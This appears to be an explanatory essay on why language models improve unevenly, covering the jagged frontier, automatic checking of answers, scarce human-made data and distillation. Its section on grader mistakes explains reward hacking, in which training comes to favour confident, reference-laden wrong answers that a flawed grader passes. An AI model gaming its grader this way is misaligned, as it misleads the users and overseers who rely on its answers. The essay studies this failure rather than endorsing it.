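# Why AI improves unevenly: automatic checking, human-made data and progress outside mathematics and code

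## What uneven ability means and how language models acquire abilities

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, computer code or mathematics in answer to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on them. The models' abilities are uneven, as two releases in November 2026 show. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had found it with Claude, the company's model, and wrote in the announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent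 mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 24 November Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), a test made of questions that most people find trivial. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

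The best models of late 2026 usually answer such questions correctly, so their occasional wrong answers do not mean that they cannot count. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 such questions, in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that gives credit only for consistency, over repeated runs and across the related versions. Of the remaining errors, 73% were errors of visual perception. The error rates overstate how often a model makes mistakes on everyday questions, because the group kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had missed it at least once in four attempts in a trial.

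### The jagged frontier

Researchers call the boundary between what an AI system does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. The boundary is jagged because it does not match what people find hard. A model may do one task very well and fail another that a professional would judge equally difficult.

The phrase comes from a field experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023 and the journal version to March 2026. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and 758 of its consultants took part. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with OpenAI's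 GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to instruct it.

About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop it through 18 small tasks, from listing concepts to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders who did not know who had used AI rated their answers about 32% higher. The other 373 had to tell an imaginary chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. Graders who had not seen the correct solution found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

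These numbers are out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had only one task outside the frontier, which they deliberately tested and revised beforehand until GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment therefore shows that tasks from the same consultant's week can fall on opposite sides of the frontier, but not how many fall on each side, or why. It also measured people working with a model, so its results combine the model's weakness with the consultants' willingness to trust it.

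Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the related term "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026). He contrasted it with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills are strongly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The unevenness misleads people because someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count mugs, so a user who sees a model do the mathematics expects it to be able to count mugs too.

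The boundary between what models can and cannot do also moves quickly. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that ordinary people can solve. Metz reported in April that the leading systems could not master any of them. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Any list of things that models cannot do is out of date within months, so an explanation of the unevenness has to account for the order in which abilities arrive.

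### Measuring the unevenness

For a measure of the model alone, without a human partner, there is a proposal from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by choosing a set of tasks, which may represent mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the uses that customers actually make of AI. For each task *i* they take the average human score μ and the standard deviation σ, which describes how widely human scores spread around that average. They then express the model's score *x* as a number of standard deviations above or below people:

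$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

*C* is a cap, for example 3, which keeps one enormous score from swamping the others. The jaggedness index *J* is the spread of these capped scores over all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them, has an index of 0. People are uneven too, but the index compares the model with the human average on each task, so it counts only unevenness that people in general do not share.

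Morris and colleagues do the calculation for two Google models on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean of the two capped scores | Index *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, or +1.99 | 41%, or −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or +2.29 | 75%, or +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

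On these figures the newer model is both better and more even. The example is explicitly only an illustration, and two tests are far too few to characterise a model. Adding more tests would not fix a second problem, which is that tests have a maximum score. AIME has fifteen questions, so a perfect paper earns about +2.5, and even a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would gain almost nothing there over Gemini 3 Pro. Once a model reaches the top score in its strong subject, any progress in its weak subject lowers the index, whether or not the real gap is closing. The tests also use different human comparison groups, with keen young mathematicians for the contest and ordinary people for the puzzles. For now the index is best read as a precise definition of "uneven", and nobody has yet used it to measure a wide range of work.

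### How a model gets its abilities

Developers train a model in stages, which they often mix and repeat. People contribute something different to each.

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a very large collection of mostly human-written text and, at every point in it, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. People contribute by writing encyclopedia articles, news stories, forum answers and published code, mostly without meaning to train a model. Repetition and variety in the text matter a great deal. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's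 models master the Transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it, and that the original paper contributes little by comparison. The training text contains much less about things that people do without writing them down.

A model trained only to predict the next symbol can learn to solve hard problems and still fail at easy ones. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote out each board and its solution as a string of symbols for the model to learn to predict. The trained model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution and on one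 that was already solved. It gave its mistaken opening moves a probability above 97%. Random scrambling almost never produces an easy board, so the model had seen practically none in training.

In the next stage, the model learns from demonstrations. It still learns by prediction, but on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples in which someone does a task well. An example may be a question with a good answer, or an expert demonstration (also called a trajectory), which records each step a skilled person takes. Developers have been hiring more qualified people to provide these examples. Forethought, a research organisation, cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training material, and describes how Scale AI, a company that sells training data, has moved from casual online workers towards experts with credentials. A program or another model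 can also supply the examples, which are then called synthetic data, as Bhatia's million solutions were.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need worked examples. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely next time. The model can therefore find methods that no one showed it, provided the score rewards the right thing. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Elsewhere, people often act as graders by comparing two answers and picking the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those choices so that it can score millions more attempts. Alternatively, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and another model applies it.

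People also build the tasks, called RL environments. Each is a simulated job with a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a score. The startup Mechanize, for instance, makes environments out of real software systems. RL therefore reduces the need for human examples but shifts part of the human work to deciding what the model should practise and what counts as success.

Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data may make a model's abilities more even, while demonstrations and RL with a verifier may make them less even by pushing the model towards specific goals. They propose this as a possibility to investigate and have not tested it.

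### Three ways for data to be scarce

"Running out of data" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too little of a kind of data it already has, as when a model has been trained on all of Wikipedia and would benefit from more text like it. A shortage of quality means the data show the right skill at too low a level. For example, there may be plenty of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, but few that an expert has written out clearly step by step. A shortage of coverage means the data do not show a skill at all. A collection may hold thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of an analyst building one.

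Bhatia's puzzle shows why more data of the same kind may leave a gap in coverage. About one random board in three million lies within twenty moves of the solution, so ten million more would add only about three of these, and almost certainly none a single move away. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Gans (2026), makes the point more generally by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with planks that sag where the span is long. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer spans. This assumes that new pylons follow the same pattern as the old. A developer who knows where the long spans are can add pylons there instead, by buying data that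 covers the model's weak areas.

A field can have plenty of one kind of training data and little of another. Law has many good finished contracts, because companies listed in the United States must file their important agreements with the regulator, and experienced lawyers wrote many of them. The reasoning and negotiation behind the contracts are mostly missing, including what the client feared, which clause came from an older deal and why it needed changing, what the other side struck out, and which wording a senior partner refused to sign. This history is in emails and marked-up drafts that law firms keep confidential. A model trained on the filed contracts may therefore write a convincing agreement that suits a different client. Programmers routinely save their work change by change, often with a colleague's comments, and much of that record is public. But even AI research, which consists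 largely of programming, has a similar gap. Forethought observes that code is plentiful but data demonstrating good research taste, the sense of which experiment is worth running, are much scarcer.

There are three views on why language models have advanced so much faster in mathematics and programming than in work such as drafting contracts or advising chief executives. The first is that progress depends on automatic checking, so models improve fastest where a program can easily and reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. The second is that progress depends on human-made data, so models do well where people have left a large, good and complete record of how the work is done. The third, which Forethought defends, is that the lack of data is a real but temporary limit, because AI systems that do AI research will find learning methods that need no more examples than a person does.

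## The view that automatic checking sets the pace

In the 1980s, the best way to guess which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether a programmer could write down the rules. Typing, bookkeeping and hand calculation were obvious candidates. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that for today's AI the best question is whether a machine can check the result. A developer can now state a goal, score attempts at it, and let training search for a program that scores well, without knowing the rules of the job.

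Karpathy writes that a model can practise a task in this way only if the task is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (the model can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Repairing software meets all three conditions because a computer can quickly restore the broken program, run thousands of copies at once and test each repair. Advising a chief executive meets none of them, since the company cannot be returned to its earlier state, and the results take years to appear and have many causes besides the advice. When a model cannot practise a task, it has to rely on imitating people, which Karpathy considers a weaker method, or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. He thinks this explains the jagged frontier, in which models improve quickly at puzzles with correct answers, sometimes surpassing the best experts,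 but lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that need common sense.

### Learning from a verifier

The argument rests on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Karpathy, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes, calls the major new training stage of 2025. In each round the model writes several attempts at one task, which differ because it picks each token partly at random, and the verifier scores them, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely. In its simplest form the change is a policy-gradient update:

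$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* for the task, and *y*ᵢ for the *i*-th of *n* attempts. The term π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes that attempt with its present numbers. The attempt's score is *r*ᵢ, and *b* is the average score of all *n* attempts. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to adjust θ that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

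Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Automatic checking gives a model little feedback, because a single score covers the whole attempt. A pointless detour in a right answer earns as much credit as the step that solved the problem, and only averaging over many attempts separates the two. The attempts are also long. The reasoning model R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the release of May 2025, according to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A verdict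 of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information about all that text. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, even Karpathy calls reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks everything else is much worse.

A method this wasteful needs checking that takes very little time or labor. If a person took five minutes to grade an attempt, a million attempts would take about 42 years of full-time work. A program that needs one second per attempt would finish in about 17 minutes on a thousand processors. *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, a spring 2025 essay by former OpenAI board member Toner, gives this as the main reason AI companies train so heavily on mathematics and code. With human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to read, and harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. With automatic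 grading, computing power becomes the main limit, and the companies were bringing large new computing clusters into service when the essay appeared.

Toner adds that practice against a verifier can make a model better than humans at a task. Training against a verifier rewards any method that works, while training to predict the next token pushes a model towards what people already write. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best human players.

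Verifiers also help after training has ended. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in fifty independent attempts. A proof checker can immediately identify the correct attempts, but a person without a verifier has fifty plausible answers, of which about five are right. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles by making 1,024 attempts at each one. OpenAI did not disclose how it chose the answer to submit.

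### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the argument into a general rule. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are far harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

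Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to a programming task and to the contract drafting discussed earlier.

| Wei's condition | Repairing a program that has tests | Drafting a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Largely, if they accept the tests | Lawyers agree on gross errors and differ on much else |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | An experienced lawyer needs an hour or more |
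| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, with more computers | Only with more lawyers |
| The check tracks real quality closely | Yes, if the tests cover the program well | Poorly, since a flaw may surface only in a dispute years later |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | By the share of tests passed | Rankings vary with the reader |

Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still not meet these conditions. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. Writing a poem under strict constraints has no single right answer, yet checking the constraints is fairly easy. People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This is slow, but they only have to do it once, and a computer can then check any number of attempts.

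Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks anyone has proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without these properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. The word "proportional" is also too precise, because nobody has a unit of verifiability. The name Wei uses on another page of his site, the "verifier's rule", fits better.

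The law has done better as a forecast. Wei expected that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions would be solved within a few years, and pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. In such work the system does not have to generalise, because it only needs a good answer to that one problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later went beyond the forecast. A proof checker meets Wei's first four conditions very well but gives no partial credit for a nearly finished proof, so a mathematician or the model has to judge whether an approach is promising.

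### When the grader makes mistakes

Wei's fourth condition, that the check should track real quality, matters because a grader that passes too many wrong answers can reward more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a model might get 10% of its attempts at a task right, and a grader might pass 95% of those. In 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and 95 of them pass. If the grader also passes 1% of the 900 wrong attempts, it rewards 9 of them, so 95 of the 104 rewarded attempts (91%) are right. If it passes 20% of the wrong attempts, it rewards 180 of them, so only 95 of the 275 rewarded attempts (35%) are right.

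For the general formula, let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *s* the share of right attempts that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it passes. Right attempts that pass make up *ps* of the total, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of rewarded attempts that are truly right is therefore

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The result depends heavily on *p*. When half of the attempts are right, 83% of the lenient grader's rewards still go to right answers, even though it passes 20% of wrong ones. The strict grader passes only 1% of wrong answers, but when just one attempt in a hundred is right, only 49% of its rewards go to right answers. The grader therefore has to be stricter on tasks that are harder for the model, and developers most want to train on the tasks that the model usually fails.

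The damage from grading mistakes depends on their kind as well as their number. If the lenient grader errs at random, right attempts earn 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.20, so training still favours right answers. The average push towards right answers is proportional to the difference between these two rewards, *s* − *f*, which is 0.75 for the lenient grader and 0.94 for the strict one. Random leniency weakens the push by about a fifth and makes it noisier, but a developer can compensate with more attempts.

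Now suppose that the same 20% of bad answers pass because they share a feature, such as a confident tone and a show of references, and that the grader passes every answer with that feature. A confident wrong answer now earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.95 on average. Training makes both more likely, but it favours the confident wrong answers, which replace the right ones over many rounds. Researchers call this reward hacking. Fields without a verifier are exposed to it because the people or models that grade the work tend to have consistent weaknesses, which a model can discover by trial and error. A central question for those fields is therefore whether rubrics and AI graders can be strict enough.

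Automatic checking has limits in software too. The programmer Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, argues that what a machine checks depends on who chose the checks, and that two people would not write the same tests for the same system. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes a fault that tests can miss. A coding agent built him a website where customers sign in with one company's account and pay through another's. The agent matched payments to customers by email address, so anyone who used a different address for each account would not have received what they paid for. The code would pass tests in which every customer has a single address.

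### Do some tasks have a ceiling?

The arguments so far concern training. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, looks for a limit in the tasks themselves, using information theory. Entropy, written *H*(*Y*), measures in bits how uncertain the wanted output *Y* is before anyone has seen the request. Mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the number of those bits that the request *X* removes. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share removed:

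$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

If a client could want any of sixteen equally likely contracts, there are 4 bits of uncertainty. A request that rules out all but four leaves 2 bits, so it removes half the uncertainty and the ceiling is 0.5. The client's emails would narrow the four to two, closing a resolvable gap of 0.25. The choice between the last two depends on the reader's taste, which no document can settle, so the remaining 0.25 is a subjective gap. A model computes its output from the request, so however large the model is, its output cannot contain more information about the wanted contract than the request does.

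Majumdar sorts tasks by these gaps. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have neither gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the resolvable one. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective gap, so their ceiling stays below 1. On this account the jagged frontier follows the ceilings, and Majumdar finds some support in benchmark scores. Where the leading models' scores have bunched together, they are close to full marks on mathematics tests but well below on most writing tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because graders may be reluctant to give full marks for writing.

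The mathematics is correct, but it explains less than Majumdar suggests. The ceiling applies to anyone working from the same request, including an experienced lawyer. It can explain why models trail experts only if the experts know something the models were not told, and better information would close that gap.

"Verifiable" also means something different here than in Wei's law. Majumdar uses it for tasks whose answer the request fully determines, whether or not anyone can find or check that answer. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis has not changed since 1859, so proving it had a ceiling of 1 throughout the 167 years in which nobody could do it. Majumdar concedes in an appendix that a fully determined task may be too hard to compute. A task's ceiling therefore does not determine how soon models will reach it.

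Where a particular task falls depends on what counts as the same answer. Many different programs can meet one specification, so even code would fall short of a ceiling of 1 if the model had to reproduce one exact text. Majumdar avoids this by treating all programs that pass the tests as a single answer. If all contracts that a competent lawyer would accept counted as one answer, much of the gap in contract drafting would close too. He replies that people disagree about which answers to subjective tasks are acceptable, so no fixed grader can agree with everyone. That is correct, and it is the part of his argument that matters for training, since people who disagree give inconsistent scores. This point amounts to Wei's first condition.

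Majumdar also argues that errors build up in long outputs. If every token has at least a probability ε of ruining the answer, and nothing written later can repair the damage, then an answer of *L* tokens succeeds with probability at most *e*^(−ε*L*). If ε is one in a thousand, that is at most 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. Reasoning models do not fit the assumption that damage is permanent, because they sometimes notice a mistake, go back and try again, as Toner notes. Majumdar shows that a checker that corrects errors along the way slows the decline. Programs and formal proofs suit such a checker because most of their errors show up close to where they occur, whereas a flaw in a poem may be visible only once the poem is complete. This supports the checking view and helps to explain how a proof of 17 million lines can be free of errors.

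### What developers choose to train on

Karpathy no longer holds that checking explains everything. At a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in April 2026, he said that the pattern was probably a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (transcript in Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). A written summary, which an AI model drafted and he checked, gives a rough formula in which a peak in ability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that the leading companies choose what to put into reinforcement learning based on expected revenue, and that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

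Karpathy's favourite puzzle at the time was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models advised walking because it was so close, although the car has to be there for the wash. The same models could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines. The car wash answer is easy to check, so easy checking cannot be enough to make a model good at something. Karpathy thinks that companies have never trained their models on many checkable tasks because the skills would earn little. Toner makes the same observation about poems with strict constraints. Karpathy also attributes an improvement in GPT-4's chess to chess data that OpenAI added to its pretraining.

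These factors are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Programming has automatic tests, but Toner also lists its proven profitability, the companies' own expertise in it, the prestige of solving difficult problems, and the usefulness of step-by-step thinking. Programmers have also published an enormous record of their work. Rapid progress in programming therefore fits a theory based on any one of these factors. Fields that have some factors but not others are more informative, such as one that is easy to check but neglected, or one that is hard to check but attracts a lot of money. Karpathy's formula does not separate the factors either, because its terms have no units and partly overlap, with economic value having its effect largely by attracting training attention.

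Karpathy also believes that people can make almost everything verifiable with enough effort, and suggests that a panel of AI judges might do a reasonable job even for writing. He finds that models write bloated, awkward code that works, and suspects that training gives little or no reward for elegance. He sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward. If he is right, verifiability is largely a matter of cost, and the view that checking sets the pace becomes an economic one, in which models improve first where a good grader is cheap compared with what the skill will earn. A company could then make a field improve sooner by paying for a grader. Scale AI makes a similar case in the abstract of its talk *New Frontier of AI*, where it blames weak or delayed verification for slow progress in research planning and strategic decisions, and proposes training on rubrics. Scale AI sells training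 data, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

The checking view is also weaker if practice in one field improves work in another. Toner saw signs of this in 2025, since backtracking from a mistake and breaking a problem into parts are useful well beyond mathematics. Her best guess was that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of the work people want from AI, but that skills learned there would carry over well enough for AI to learn the rest from only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples per field. For most fields, people would have to supply those examples.

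## The view that human-made data sets the pace

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that language models became good at code because programmers had supplied examples long before anyone thought of training a model on them, and that the tidiness of programming problems mattered less. GitHub and similar sites hold about 28 million public projects. Each year programmers add more than a billion commits (saved changes, usually with a short explanation) and 500 million merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted, often after discussion). Training on this record exposes a model to bug reports, first attempts at repairs, reviewers' objections and the versions finally accepted.

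Scientists publish plenty of papers, but these are written at the end of the work and rarely show how the researchers chose the experiment, what they did when it failed, or which remark from a colleague changed their minds. Von Werra expects AI to stay weak in science until someone records that process, for example in structured experiment logs. Synthetic data filled the gap in mathematics but cannot easily do so in science, because testing a claim about the physical world often means running an experiment.

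This account explains the early models better than automatic checking does. They wrote competent recipes, advertisements and news summaries, which are common on the web but can't be checked by a program. They were bad at mathematics, which is among the easiest subjects to check. Von Werra grants that larger models explain part of the later improvement in mathematics, but he credits most of it to better data. Developers searched the web for university exercises, and the Chinese company Alibaba gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic, for its model Qwen2.5-Math. He gives no measurement that separates the two causes. The history of the early models shows what governs ability when a model only imitates people, but they had hardly practised against verifiers, so it leaves open what governs ability once that practice begins.

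### How much more data a model needs than a person

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, reached a similar view by comparing models with human learners. His essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* appeared in June 2026, five months before he sharply shortened his forecasts for AI. He saw little sign that models had become much more sample-efficient, meaning able to learn a skill from less data. In his view, developers had mostly given them more and better data.

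A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel says this is close to a million times as much, though the ratio could be as low as about 50,000 on his figures. People also learn physical skills from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all sixteen years of earlier experience count as practice, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars.

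The comparison of tokens is somewhat unfair, because a model's training covers law, medicine and dozens of languages, more than any one person learns. Patel's better evidence is how many people it takes to teach a model each additional skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but a pretrained model still needs, by his estimate, at least hundreds of experts per skill to write sample solutions, draft rubrics and explain their reasoning. Companies that supply training data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers. The model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, where a student makes one or two.

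Patel thinks evolution more plausibly gave humans good learning rules, which each brain applies within a lifetime, than the equivalent of pretraining. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1 to 2% of which codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. He also answers the objection that the senses supply the missing data. Sights and sounds might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

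The third objection is that larger models need less data, so a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. Here the answer is a calculation. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to many training runs in 2022, gives a model's average prediction error *L* as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), *D* the number of training tokens, *E* an error that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way, the middle term equals β/α times the last one, or 0.82 times with the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last one could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the total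 error. The developer could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, against a gap that he puts at thousands to millions. The law describes only networks and training methods like those in the original experiments, so a new method could escape it, but building larger versions of the present models would not close the gap.

He does not conclude that AI will fail at office work. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can pay for itself on common tasks. The inefficiency matters for rare problems, which nobody can train for in advance.

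Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the importance of the experts in an August 2026 debate with Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). He doubts that removing the last two doublings of expert data would have mattered much. He thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use AI to build them. He also guesses that the companies spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would still stop without it.

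The reply is fair but proves little, since a small share of spending is compatible with either answer. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as data. Greenblatt counts better selection of web pages as research because it needs no new human writing, whereas von Werra thinks curating data is a large part of what makes a model good. On both views, the existing human record could be indispensable even if the number of newly hired experts isn't what limits progress.

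### Work that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) adds to Patel's argument by claiming, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that more efficient learning would not help if there were nothing to learn from. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes writing about a task from a record of the task itself. A program is the work that a programmer does, so a model that learns to predict code learns to do the job, whereas a book on negotiation only describes the work. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. To show how much AI coding depends on existing code, he imagines AI companies trying to build a coding model if the internet had never existed. He guesses that this would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks AI companies are in that position now for most other work.

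Some of the missing knowledge exists only in people's heads. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagined every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. Even then, he would expect months of recording before training could start, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the data.

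Other knowledge does not exist yet. Nobody can record which of several drone designs will help an army most until soldiers have flown them, or which product customers will prefer until they have had the choice. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out information that no planner could collect beforehand. A simulation built inside an AI company would also lack that information. Reed concludes that AI has to acquire such skills through use in the real economy.

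Some of Reed's examples support the data view better than others. He reports that Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but plays it poorly. Dominion has fixed rules and a winner, so a developer could let a model practise against itself, as AlphaZero did, without any human games. The poor play may only mean that no company has trained a model this way. Raising money for a start-up is a better example, because it has neither a public record nor a quick and reliable score. Reed's underlying argument is about practice, and a human record is one of several things that make practice possible. He also says his claim about what data the companies lack is partly a guess.

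### The argument from distillation

If a model's ability comes mostly from its data, a rival should be able to copy the ability by copying the data. Developers do something close to this with a technique called distillation. They send a stronger model many requests, usually through its paid interface for programmers, and train their own weaker model to predict the replies.

A customer can obtain the leader's replies this way, but not its network design, training settings or engineering tricks. Patel argues that if those hidden things drove progress, rivals would need a long time to catch up. Yet the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

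Experiments confirm that text alone can transfer a good deal of ability from one model to another. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that solved under 1% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on the worked reasoning of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised it to between 52 and 55%. The large gain did not carry over to harder competition problems, where training on answers alone brought the model to 11% and training on worked reasoning brought it to only 12 to 16%.

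The size of the model being trained also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its output. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest, while one of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, and another, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses.

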